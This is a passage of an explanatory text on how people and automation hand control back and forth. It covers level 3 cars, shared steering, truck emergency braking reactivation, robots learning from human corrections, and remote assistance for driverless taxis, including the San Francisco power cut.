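The sensor range is much shorter than the distance the car covers in ten seconds. At 130 km/h, an object 150 metres away is about four seconds ahead. A car with the minimum range that detects a stopped lorry therefore has to brake or steer around it without waiting for the driver. The regulation bases the sensor ranges on braking at 5 metres per second squared and requires harder braking, if necessary, when a collision is imminent.

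The driver's ten seconds are more useful when the car can predict the limit. If the system can't continue past a motorway exit, it must issue the transition demand early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, that is at least 525 metres before the exit. For an event the car could not predict, such as missing lane markings, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, and keep driving safely in the meantime.

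Many simulator studies test a harder takeover than an approved level 3 car should ever require. They give the driver a few seconds to avoid a blocked lane, while an approved car has to handle the obstacle without the driver's help. Their results apply more directly to level 2, where the driver has to catch the automation's mistakes.

### Trading or sharing the wheel

The driver of a car with level 2 automation has to watch the road anyway, so she could also keep steering. With haptic shared control, in which driver and automation both apply force to the steering wheel, she can correct the car's path without switching the automation off. The Dutch researchers David Abbink and Joost de Winter disagree about whether this is better than traded control, and have debated it in front of their students for about a decade.

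Abbink argues that traded control suits aircraft better than cars. Airlines select and train their pilots and put two in the cockpit, and pilots usually have more time to respond. Most drivers are amateurs, and a car can hit something within seconds. Abbink expects drivers who stay involved in the steering to notice the automation's limits earlier and keep more of their skill.

His best evidence is a 2008 experiment by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all the drivers who had handed over the steering went off the road. In a 2012 study, people kept to their lane better with haptic shared control than when they steered without help.

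De Winter replies that a silent failure at the entrance to a curve is unlikely, and that the everyday gains from shared steering are small. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, giving up some of the safety it might have provided. This looks like overreliance, although the researchers prevented it by weakening the steering forces at high speed.

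De Winter also sees a risk of mode confusion when the driver and the automation share control. If the driver happens to follow the automation's path, or holds the wheel loosely, the forces can be too faint to feel, so she may not know whether the system is on. Carmakers therefore add status lights, and warnings to keep her hands on the wheel. If she tries to change lanes while the automation is steering to stay in the lane, they push the wheel in opposite directions. Software that predicts her intentions can reduce these conflicts but won't always be right, as the conflicts between robot operators and the automatic switcher suggested.

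His strongest case for traded control comes from emergencies. In a 2020 simulator study by Akshay Bhardwaj and colleagues, an automatic system steered around a pedestrian, either alone or by guiding the driver's hands. The researchers also tested what happened when the automation did nothing or steered into oncoming traffic. Using their results, de Winter estimated the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of cases and into traffic in the other 1%:

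| Arrangement | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation steers alone | 10 |
| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

The figure of 10 follows from the assumed 1% failure rate, so it is not evidence of how reliable such a system would be on a real road. The other two figures are more informative because they show that drivers often prevented correct automation from avoiding the pedestrian. However, when the automation was idle or wrong, traded control led to more collisions than shared control did.

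Abbink would exclude emergency systems from the comparison because they act in the last second or so, when a person could not, and nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter thinks this dismisses an inconvenient counterexample. Abbink's argument is stronger for long periods of reliance, since a driver can steer for herself all day and still have automatic emergency braking. The emergency results show that a person should sometimes be unable to interfere, which is compatible with sharing control during the rest of the drive.

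Both sides also cite crash figures, but these prove little because neither compares the two kinds of control over the same distance and on the same roads. Abbink cites almost 400 crashes that carmakers reported to US authorities in under a year for vehicles with automated driving technology, and de Winter cites the 1.35 million people who die on the world's roads every year.

A 2022 test-track study by Sebastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues compared traded and shared control more directly, using the same steering software for both. The software steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control could correct the path and keep the automation on, but had to push against the wheel. Drivers preferred shared control. The study tested only one kind of mistake, though, and Petermeijer warns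 that after long use drivers might keep their hands on the wheel without paying attention.

Petermeijer proposes a compromise: trading control where the surroundings are simple, takeover requests can come early and the car can stop safely by itself. Sharing control would suit more complicated roads, where nobody can predict when the automation will fail. This is a hypothesis, and better automation would make trading work on more roads.

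The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Abbink accepts that traded control is best once carmakers are willing to take responsibility for what the automation does. He objects to trading control while the driver remains responsible, as at level 2. The motorway systems that Regulation No. 157 covers come close to meeting Petermeijer's conditions, while a level 2 system on city streets does not.

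### Asking for a decision instead of the wheel

In both trading and sharing, the person who helps the car also steers it. Walch and colleagues describe a third arrangement, which they call cooperation. The driver makes one decision for the car, such as when to overtake, and the car carries it out. She doesn't take the wheel, and her involvement ends once she has decided.

When a car is stuck behind a lorry that blocks its sensors' view, for example, the driver may be able to see past the lorry and tell the car whether the road is clear. Because she gives only a coarse command and leaves the steering to the car, she avoids the delay of moving her hands to the controls and the half-minute of unsteady steering that may follow.

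The driver still has to understand the traffic, and a wrong answer could send the car into an oncoming vehicle. Cooperation also works only if the car can wait safely while she thinks. It therefore suits situations where the automation can drive but lacks a piece of information, and it helps little if the steering or the sensors have failed. Walch and colleagues propose cooperation as a category but do not test whether drivers make these decisions well.

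### Eyes-off cars and the newer rules

Honda leased 100 cars with a level 3 traffic-jam feature in Japan in 2021. Later that year, Mercedes-Benz won approval in Germany for Drive Pilot under Regulation No. 157. Drive Pilot could control the car on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h while the driver worked or read the news on the car's screen. Germany later approved a version for speeds up to 95 km/h. BMW introduced a level 3 feature in its 7 Series in Germany in 2024.

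In January 2026, the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes-Benz was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because demand was weak and the technology was expensive. A level 3 car needs backup equipment to keep driving after many kinds of failure and then stop by itself, but the driver can look away only on the roads and at the speeds the system supports. A level 2 system can work in more places with less equipment, because the driver is the backup. General Motors had nevertheless announced in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off driving from 2028, starting with an electric Cadillac.

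Regulators have also moved to allow more capable level 2 systems. UN Regulation No. 171 (available on EUR-Lex) sets minimum safety requirements for them, and in January 2026 a UN working party endorsed broader rules that permit features the earlier ones restricted. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council, criticizes the resulting "Level 2++" technology as risky. These cars do more of the driving while the person remains responsible for watching. Abbink objects to this combination, and Endsley's automation conundrum predicts that it will leave drivers unprepared.

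In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for cars that monitor the road themselves. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the automation must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must run an audited safety programme, record safety data in each vehicle and keep monitoring performance after sale. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to work for vehicles with automated driving systems, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. The new rules do not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

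UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but part of the package will take longer. A United Nations treaty notice (2026) gives countries six months to object to the new Regulation No. 185, which would govern the approval of automated driving systems. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, so the regulation can't count as adopted before late January 2027.

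Regulation No. 185 could change how carmakers decide when to ask the driver to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they already have approval under Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its system is safe. A carmaker might then have to justify its own takeover time. Average times from simulators would be weak support, and the carmaker would need evidence about the slowest drivers and about what its car does when they never respond.

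## Handing control back and learning from interventions

A driver who takes over from a lane-keeping system and forgets to switch it back on will soon notice, because she has to keep steering. If she forgets to switch on a safety system that acts only in emergencies, she may not notice until she needs it. Designers therefore need to plan how the automation is switched back on. Truck brakes are an example of what can happen when they rely on the driver to remember.

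### The truck brake assistant

A truck's emergency braking system uses radar, and sometimes cameras, to detect a vehicle ahead. It warns the driver and brakes if she does not react. The EU has required it on many new trucks and buses since November 2018. The German Road Safety Council's (DVR) *Stellungnahme zur UN-Regelung Nr. 131 für Notbremsassistenten (AEBS) in Güterkraftfahrzeugen und Omnibussen* (2021) cites an estimate that early versions cut rear-end crashes on German motorways by 37%.

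Some drivers switch the system off because it reacts when they see no danger. Herrmann's example is a truck that brakes because a car joining the motorway pulls in close in front of it. Schmidt and Herrmann claimed that forgetting to switch the system back on regularly causes accidents, but they cited no source, and the available evidence is weaker than their claim. *Lkw-Notbremsassistenzsysteme* (Seiniger, Heinl and colleagues, 2020), a report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, mentions a study that includes at least one crash in which the system had reportedly been off. DVR describes 51 serious rear-end crashes by trucks on motorways in Lower Saxony in 2020. In about four of them, a truck with emergency braking hit stationary vehicles without braking. The driver might have switched the system off or overridden it, or the sensors might have missed the obstacle. Forgetting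 is a credible danger, but these figures don't show how common it is.

When Seiniger and colleagues wrote their report, the rules let drivers switch the system off at any time but required it to come back on whenever the engine started. On a long drive, the next engine start could be hours away.

To find out whether drivers needed the switch, Seiniger and colleagues drove a truck with one of the most advanced systems then on sale for about 1,300 kilometres, mostly on motorways. The system gave five warnings, three of which they counted as false, and never braked without cause. A road sign beside a bend triggered one false warning, and the start of a guardrail in motorway roadworks apparently triggered another. The system gave no false warnings on ordinary stretches of motorway, and the researchers could not reproduce drivers' complaints that it reacted while they were overtaking.

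The absence of false braking is only weak evidence that it is rare. Data from another group of trucks suggested that warnings outnumber full braking by about ten to one, so the researchers estimated that they would have needed to drive well over 10,000 kilometres to measure how often false braking occurs. The locations of the false warnings are more useful to a designer. A driver who wants the system off in roadworks needs it off only for minutes, but the switch could leave it off for the rest of the trip.

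### Off switch, emergency stop and intervention button

Herrmann proposes an intervention button that pauses the brake assistant for a preset time and then signals that the assistant is active again. The table compares this button with the two better-known controls.

| Control | What happens to the automation | How it resumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | It stays off | The driver switches it on or restarts the engine | She may forget |
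| Emergency stop | It shuts down completely | Someone goes through a restart procedure | People avoid using it because restarting is slow and costly |
| Intervention button | It pauses but keeps running in the background | It resumes by itself, or earlier if the driver presses again | The preset time may not suit the situation |

People who avoid the emergency stop may let a bad process continue, or work around it by changing the surrounding procedures and leaving the machine alone. An intervention button gives them a less drastic option.

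The benefit of a timer that turns automatic braking back on depends on how people use it. As an invented example, suppose a driver needs automatic braking off for five minutes at the start of a three-hour trip and remembers to switch it back on 95% of the time. With a plain switch, it is off for an average of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 180 = 13.75 minutes. If a timer restores it after 15 minutes and she remembers as often as before, the average falls to 5.5 minutes. But if she comes to rely on the timer and never switches it back on herself, it is off for 15 minutes every time, slightly longer than the average with the plain switch. The timer still prevents her from driving all three hours without automatic braking. The preset time should therefore be close to the time drivers actually need.

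### Four ways to end an intervention

**A timer** is the simplest way to hand control back. *Intervention and EUD*, by Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling, gives the example of the "party button" on many heating systems, which keeps a house warm for one night before the normal programme returns the next day. For trucks, the Institute for Global Automotive Regulatory Research's *Draft change to the UN Regulation No. 131* (2022) would reactivate the emergency braking system after 15 minutes. According to Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, countries adopted new UN requirements for these systems in July 2022. The requirements have applied to new vehicle types since September 2025 and will apply to all new vehicles from September 2028.

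A timer can restore automatic braking too late or too soon. At 80 km/h, a truck covers 20 kilometres in 15 minutes, so it may leave the roadworks early and travel most of that distance unprotected. In longer roadworks, automatic braking could return while the driver still needs it off. A driver could also keep it off indefinitely by pressing the button every 15 minutes. Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, in *From Interaction to Intervention*, suggest making frequent repeats harder, and Seiniger and colleagues propose blocking the button for a while after each use. Either measure would also obstruct a driver who soon reaches a second set of roadworks.

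An event, such as reaching a certain speed, can end the intervention. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* records two proposals for trucks. Germany wanted automatic emergency braking to switch back on as soon as the truck exceeded 30 km/h, while the carmakers' association OICA wanted it to switch back on after 15 minutes of continuous driving above 70 km/h.

Both events are imperfect signs that the driver no longer needs automatic braking turned off. The false warning at the guardrail came at about 75 km/h, so the German rule would have restored the system where she had a reason to disable it. Under the industry's rule, read literally, the system would never come back on in a truck that slowed below 70 km/h every ten minutes. That could easily happen in heavy traffic, where the risk of hitting the end of a queue is high. A snow plough can block the sensor, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a further proposal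 to keep the system off if it detects this.

An event is sometimes a better trigger than a timer for turning automation back on. Herrmann and colleagues describe an elderly person whose floor sensors call for help if she falls. Someone switches them off while her grandchildren roll around on the carpet, and nobody switches them on again. A timer might restart them during the visit, so Herrmann and colleagues suggest resuming monitoring when she is alone. The system would then have to detect reliably that the visitors had left, or she would still be without an alarm.

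**An explicit command** lets the person choose the moment, but she may forget to give it, give it by accident, or give one that does something she doesn't expect. DVR recommends that drivers be able to interrupt emergency braking only by a "robust" action. On motorways, this could be holding the accelerator all the way down. A slight turn of the wheel or a flick of the indicator would not be enough at high speed.

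Herrmann allows the system to end an intervention if the person's actions might lead to a dangerous situation. But the person may have intervened because the system was misjudging danger. If a driver pauses automatic braking because it reacts to guardrails, a system that cancels the pause when it detects a collision risk could brake for the next guardrail. A gap between the handover and hand-back thresholds would not help here, as with the robot operators who fought an automatic switcher.

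Designers can combine these methods. Seiniger and colleagues propose letting drivers switch off a truck's automatic braking freely below a certain speed and restoring it as soon as the truck goes faster. Above that speed, drivers could switch it off only for about as long as it usually takes to pass through roadworks.

Germany has also put a legal duty on drivers. The Bundesrat's *Sechsundfünfzigste Verordnung zur Änderung straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2023) contains a draft rule requiring drivers of vehicles over 3.5 tonnes to have any mandatory emergency braking system switched on above 30 km/h. It exempts some road maintenance vehicles whose front attachments interfere with the system. The Ministerium für Inneres und Sport Sachsen-Anhalt's *Innenministerin zum Abschaltverbot von Notbremsassistenten für Lkw und Busse im Bundesrat* (2024) reports the change to the road code.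 The rule may discourage drivers from switching the system off, but it provides no reminder for drivers who forget to switch it back on.

### Mode confusion on Asiana Airlines Flight 214

A person who is controlling a machine can be wrong about which parts of it are still automatic. Herrmann and colleagues cite the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013 to show why people must be able to tell at any time whether an intervention is in effect. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in 2014.

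The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying, who was new to the aircraft type, selected an autopilot mode to descend faster. But the altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft's current altitude, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. He expected the automatic throttle to keep the speed up, but moving the levers had put it into "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed.

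The cockpit display showed the new mode, but none of the pilots noticed it. The speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137. By the time the crew tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away. It hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

The investigators named the unintended loss of automatic speed control as one of several causes. The crew had also managed the descent badly, failed to monitor the speed and waited too long to abandon the landing. The investigators also found that the automation was complex and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not explained it well enough. Mode confusion did not cause the crash by itself, since a pilot who checked the speed could have caught the mistake. But the accident shows that displaying the mode is not enough if pilots have no reason to check it.

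### Six principles for intervention interfaces

Schmidt and Herrmann derived six design principles from Shneiderman's "golden rules" for user interfaces. The right-hand column applies them to a truck with a plain off switch.

| Principle | What it requires | Truck with a plain off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Expectability and predictability | Automated behaviour does not surprise the user | Violated when the system reacts to a road sign or guardrail |
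| Communicate options for interventions | The user can see and understand what she can change | Partly met, but the switch offers no short pause |
| Exploration of interventions | She can safely try out an intervention, for example in a simulation | Violated, since she can try it only in traffic |
| Easy reversal | She can easily undo what she or the automation did | Met only if she remembers |
| Minimize required attention | The system demands little attention | Violated, since she has to keep the switch in mind |
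| Communicate how control is shared | She can tell what the machine is doing and what is up to her | Met only if she notices the indicator |

A button that turns the system off for a limited time and announces when it comes back on would largely solve the problems in the last three rows. It would not make the brakes more predictable, and drivers who often get false warnings would still want to disable the system.

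The principles are supported by argument, not testing, because Herrmann knows of no complete intervention interface to test. Researchers could partly test them in trucks by comparing how long drivers leave the braking system switched off with and without automatic reactivation.

### When an intervention should become a setting

A driver who presses a button at the same place every day is probably compensating for a bad setting. Herrmann distinguishes intervention from reconfiguration using an office coffee machine with a knob for adding more water or coffee. If turning the knob affects only one cup, it is an intervention, and the next person gets the usual coffee. If it affects every later cup, it is a reconfiguration, and the next person may not get the coffee they expect. He suggests that a well-designed machine would let the user choose between the two, and might also let her recall the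 amounts she used before.

If almost everyone adds water, the office should consider changing the default. Suppose ten people each drink one cup a day and eight of them turn the knob to add water. Changing the default reduces adjustments from eight a day to two. Control becomes coarser for most people, and the two who liked the old setting now have to adjust the machine themselves. Herrmann and colleagues would therefore have the affected users of a shared system negotiate a lasting change, or have someone with the authority approve it.

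Frequency alone is a weaker guide for safety equipment. Herrmann writes that a driver who pauses automatic braking at every motorway entrance probably needs a reconfiguration. The system could use its location to suppress the braking there and give a clear warning in the cab instead. But cars that pull in close in front of a truck can cause collisions. The driver's repeated presses show that the braking annoys her, but not that it is unnecessary. Someone would have to check how often the car ahead then slowed down sharply.

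For such a check, the system must record interventions. Herrmann also proposes that employees note their reasons for intervening, that managers review whether the automation resumes too early or too late, and that people make the final decision on any reconfiguration.

### Robots that learn from takeovers

Recorded interventions can also serve as training examples, which makes reconfiguration partly automatic. Robotics researchers have worked on this for more than a decade. A person watches the robot, takes over when it goes wrong, corrects it and lets it continue. The recorded correction becomes training data, so the next version of the robot should need less help.

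The method addresses a weakness of learning by imitation. A robot trained only on good demonstrations has never seen the situations that follow its own mistakes, so one small error is likely to lead to another. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced DAgger, in which the robot acts, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reached, and the robot retrains on all the data so far. They showed that the harm from small errors can grow with the square of a task's length under plain imitation. With DAgger, it grows only in proportion to the length, as long as single mistakes are easy to recover from. A 2019 variant, HG-DAgger, let the expert decide when to take over and used only the periods of expert control as new data.

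More recent systems also learn from whether the robot's own attempts succeed. In 2025 Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported training robots this way on precise tasks such as inserting a memory module into a circuit board and fitting a timing belt. After one to two and a half hours of training on a task, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. People intervened often early in training and hardly at all by the end.

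In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported on π\*0.6, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. Training on human corrections and the robot's own experience more than doubled the amount of work it completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and roughly halved its failures. These results don't show how much the corrections alone contributed, because the model also learned by trial and error.

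When a person corrects a robot late, the recording includes the robot's mistake, and a robot that imitates the whole recording learns to make the mistake as well as to recover from it. For example, if a robot chooses ten actions a second, starts to go wrong 1.5 seconds before the person takes over, and is then corrected for three seconds, the recording contains 15 bad actions followed by 30 good ones. Sirius, a system that Huihan Liu and colleagues presented in 2022, therefore gives little weight to the moments just before a takeover. Another approach treats the takeover itself as a penalty for what the robot had been doing, so the robot can learn even from a clumsy correction. However, a nervous person who takes over unnecessarily would then penalize good behaviour.

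Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers in which the person completes the task, especially early in training, because the robot may then overestimate its chances of success from the position it was in when the person took over. They recommend correcting the robot briefly and then letting it try again.

Human corrections can also be inconsistent. If one person steers around a box on the left and another on the right, a robot that averages their actions drives straight into it. Models that can represent several distinct options avoid this error, but they still work well only if each option is good. Physical Intelligence's method labels every human correction as a good action, which is a safer assumption for skilled operators than for casual users.

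A fall in takeovers can also overstate how much a robot has learned, because people may have stopped watching closely. Suppose takeovers fall from 20 to 5 per 100 runs, while failures that nobody prevents rise from 2 to 10. Takeovers have fallen by 75%, but total problems have fallen by only about a third, from 22 to 15. The unprevented failures also contain no human correction for the robot to copy. A team that counts only takeovers would miss both these failures and the gap they leave in its training data.

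## One person helping many driverless vehicles

A driver in an automated car, or a person correcting a robot, usually looks after only one machine. A driverless taxi company can't afford to give each vehicle its own remote operator. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the only saving over an ordinary driver would then be the lower wages of an outsourced job. Companies therefore want each operator to help many vehicles, and have to work out how many one person can manage.

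### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Robotics researchers at Brigham Young University proposed a simple formula for this in the early 2000s. It uses two quantities, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define as expected times. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she must then attend to it to restore its best performance. The number of robots one person can manage, called the fan-out, is

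fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose a robot can work acceptably for three minutes without attention (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of attention. During those three minutes the person can attend to three other robots, so she can manage four in all (the fan-out). If she steers a robot by hand, its neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is about one.

Olsen and Goodrich warn in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* against simply maximizing neglect time. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time rises while its performance falls. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take longer than the time saved. Neglect time also depends on what level of performance is acceptable. A taxi company that tolerates cars standing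 still for five minutes can give each operator more cars than one that tolerates only thirty seconds.

When the robots differ, one person can manage the team only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for her to attend to all the others. A single robot in a difficult place can therefore make the team unmanageable, even if the others need little attention.

### Waiting, understanding the scene and simultaneous requests

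The formula gives an upper limit. Crandall and colleagues note that when a person returns to a robot, its performance may keep falling while she works out what has happened. If working this out takes 30 seconds in the example above, the interaction time rises to a minute and a half and the fan-out falls from four to three. Olsen and Goodrich add that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember more about each one.

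*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added vehicle waiting time to the calculation. A vehicle may wait during an interaction with the operator, in a queue while the operator deals with another vehicle, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention. In a simulation of uncrewed aircraft, including these waits cut the predicted number of vehicles per operator by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness. The reduction was still 36% in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions.

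The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. Ten taxis that reach the same flooded road may all need help within a minute, even if each needs it only once a day on average. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the first step is to divide the requests per hour by the number one operator can handle per hour, which gives the average number of busy operators. With 600 requests an hour and 120 per operator, that average is five, but a company needs more than five operators because requests arrive in bunches.

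Normal staffing levels don't cover the largest surges in requests for help. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. In the mass emergency it considers, 147,000 vehicles could need help at once, nearly eight for each operator.

Researchers have proposed dividing the work. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites an argument that one person can't support a vehicle and oversee a fleet at once, because understanding a scene takes too much mental effort. In its scheme, a fleet manager looks for problems and passes each one to a remote operator, who handles one vehicle at a time. *FleetAgent* (2026) presents software for deciding which vehicles need an operator first.

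### How Waymo answers a vehicle's request

Waymo, which runs the driverless taxi service with the most published information about remote help, has no agents watching its vehicles drive. The vehicle starts the exchange. In February 2026, Waymo described the process to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts who was investigating remote operators:

1. The driving software encounters something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently continue.
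2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The agent answers a question or suggests a path. On average, the vehicle receives the answer within "a matter of seconds", including the time she takes to assess the scene.
4. The software keeps control of the vehicle in the meantime and often settles the question before she replies.
5. If advice arrives, the software can follow, delay or reject it. The agent then becomes available for a request from any other vehicle.

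Waymo gives the example of a car that received a suggested route but waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car reversed to make space. The agent then proposed rejoining the road, and the car did.

The agent's control is coarse, since one suggestion can replace dozens of movements of the wheel and pedals. She also avoids long periods of monitoring, which people do badly. But each request may show her a street she has never seen, and she hasn't had the minutes of driving in which a driver would have noticed the roadworks or the school bus. She must therefore use part of her few seconds to understand the scene.

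### Remote assistance and remote driving

Waymo calls it remote assistance when a distant person gives a vehicle information or advice and the vehicle does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes remote-driving stations with a 360-degree camera view, a steering wheel, pedals and a headset for hearing sounds outside the vehicle.

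Markey sent questions to seven companies, and his office published their replies in one document, which opens with a letter from Aurora's head of government relations (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The table combines the replies with further figures the companies gave his staff. The delay is a signal's one-way travel time between vehicle and operator, which is only part of the time the vehicle waits for an answer.

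| Company | What a remote person may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive | Not given |
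| Waymo | Give advice; move a stopped car onto the shoulder | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Give guidance, such as a suggested path | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets remote staff drive a car in service. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says remote driving lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Its operators can also give intermediate commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards or a new waypoint.

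Waymo's tool for clearing a traffic lane is close to the boundary between advice and driving. A specially trained agent can make a stopped car move a short distance at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, to get it onto the shoulder of a fast road. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Delay matters much more for remote driving than for answering a vehicle's questions. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report on the investigation, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at Tesla's 10 mph limit and 4.7 metres at 35 mph, so a low speed limit compensates for some of the delay. An extra 100 milliseconds makes little difference when a person only has to say whether a road is closed, because that exchange takes seconds.

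### Seventy agents and 3,000 vehicles

Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo doesn't publish how long an agent spends on a request, so the calculation below assumes 30 seconds.

At that rate, one agent can handle 120 requests an hour and 70 agents can handle 8,400, or 2.8 per vehicle. Each vehicle could ask for help about once every 21 minutes, the same interval the fan-out formula gives for 43 vehicles per person. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week, so the agents could answer one request for roughly every 2.8 miles driven.

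That seems ample for normal running, but if 1,000 vehicles asked at the same moment, the agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all, even if no other requests arrived. New requests make the backlog last much longer, because the agents can reduce it only with the capacity they have left over:

| New requests per hour | Time to clear a backlog of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 minutes |
| 4,200 | 14 minutes |
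| 7,560 | 71 minutes |
| 8,400 or more | The backlog never clears |

If an unfamiliar scene raised the time per request to 60 seconds, capacity would fall to 4,200 requests an hour, and requests arriving at the rate in the second row would create a backlog that never clears.

The figure of 70 probably overstates how many staff are available for any given request, because it includes a specialist team that deals with collisions, the police and towing, and not every agent can answer every type of request. However, some of the 3,000 vehicles are always parked, charging or under repair.

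### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

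Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to California's public utilities regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and after the rest somebody had to retrieve it.

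Slow answers caused only some of the 1,593 stops. Waymo says the count also includes cars held up by ordinary traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour and congestion from the power cut. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops rather than vehicles, and 1,500 is almost twice as many robotaxis as Waymo had in the area.

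The harm was still serious. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The simple calculation would not have predicted this. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request would have answered them in about six minutes. In the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension, they could have answered 7,700 requests. That is more than the number of dark signals Waymo reported crossing all day, and only some of those crossings needed an answer. Either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 agents were available, or the system handled the queue badly. The figure of 70 agents also dates from two months later.

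Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods of ranking and assigning requests could have made delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. Images from that evening showed Waymo cars blocking one another. The fan-out formula assumes that one robot's performance doesn't depend on another's, but an agent who answered a car in the middle of a jam couldn't have got it moving until someone freed the car in front. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted by Fortune (2025), likewise saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software.

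The cars also had a poor fallback. Waymo told the regulator that its cars wait until an agent deals with their request. This rule is cautious when one car waits for a few seconds, but when hundreds wait, it resembles the first version of Friday, the office assistant that kept its user's colleagues in a meeting room until she replied. Smith argues that a car's automation level should depend on what it does while it waits. In his view, a car that stops in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3 instead of level 4.

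Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. One command for the region then replaces separate answers for each car at each junction, which makes control coarser when agents are busiest. However, a mistake in marking the region would affect every car in it.

Zoox told Markey that it uses a different safeguard. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of taxis on offer. Reducing the number of taxis keeps demand within what the staff can handle, as long as the company does it before requests start to queue.

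### A wrong answer about a school bus

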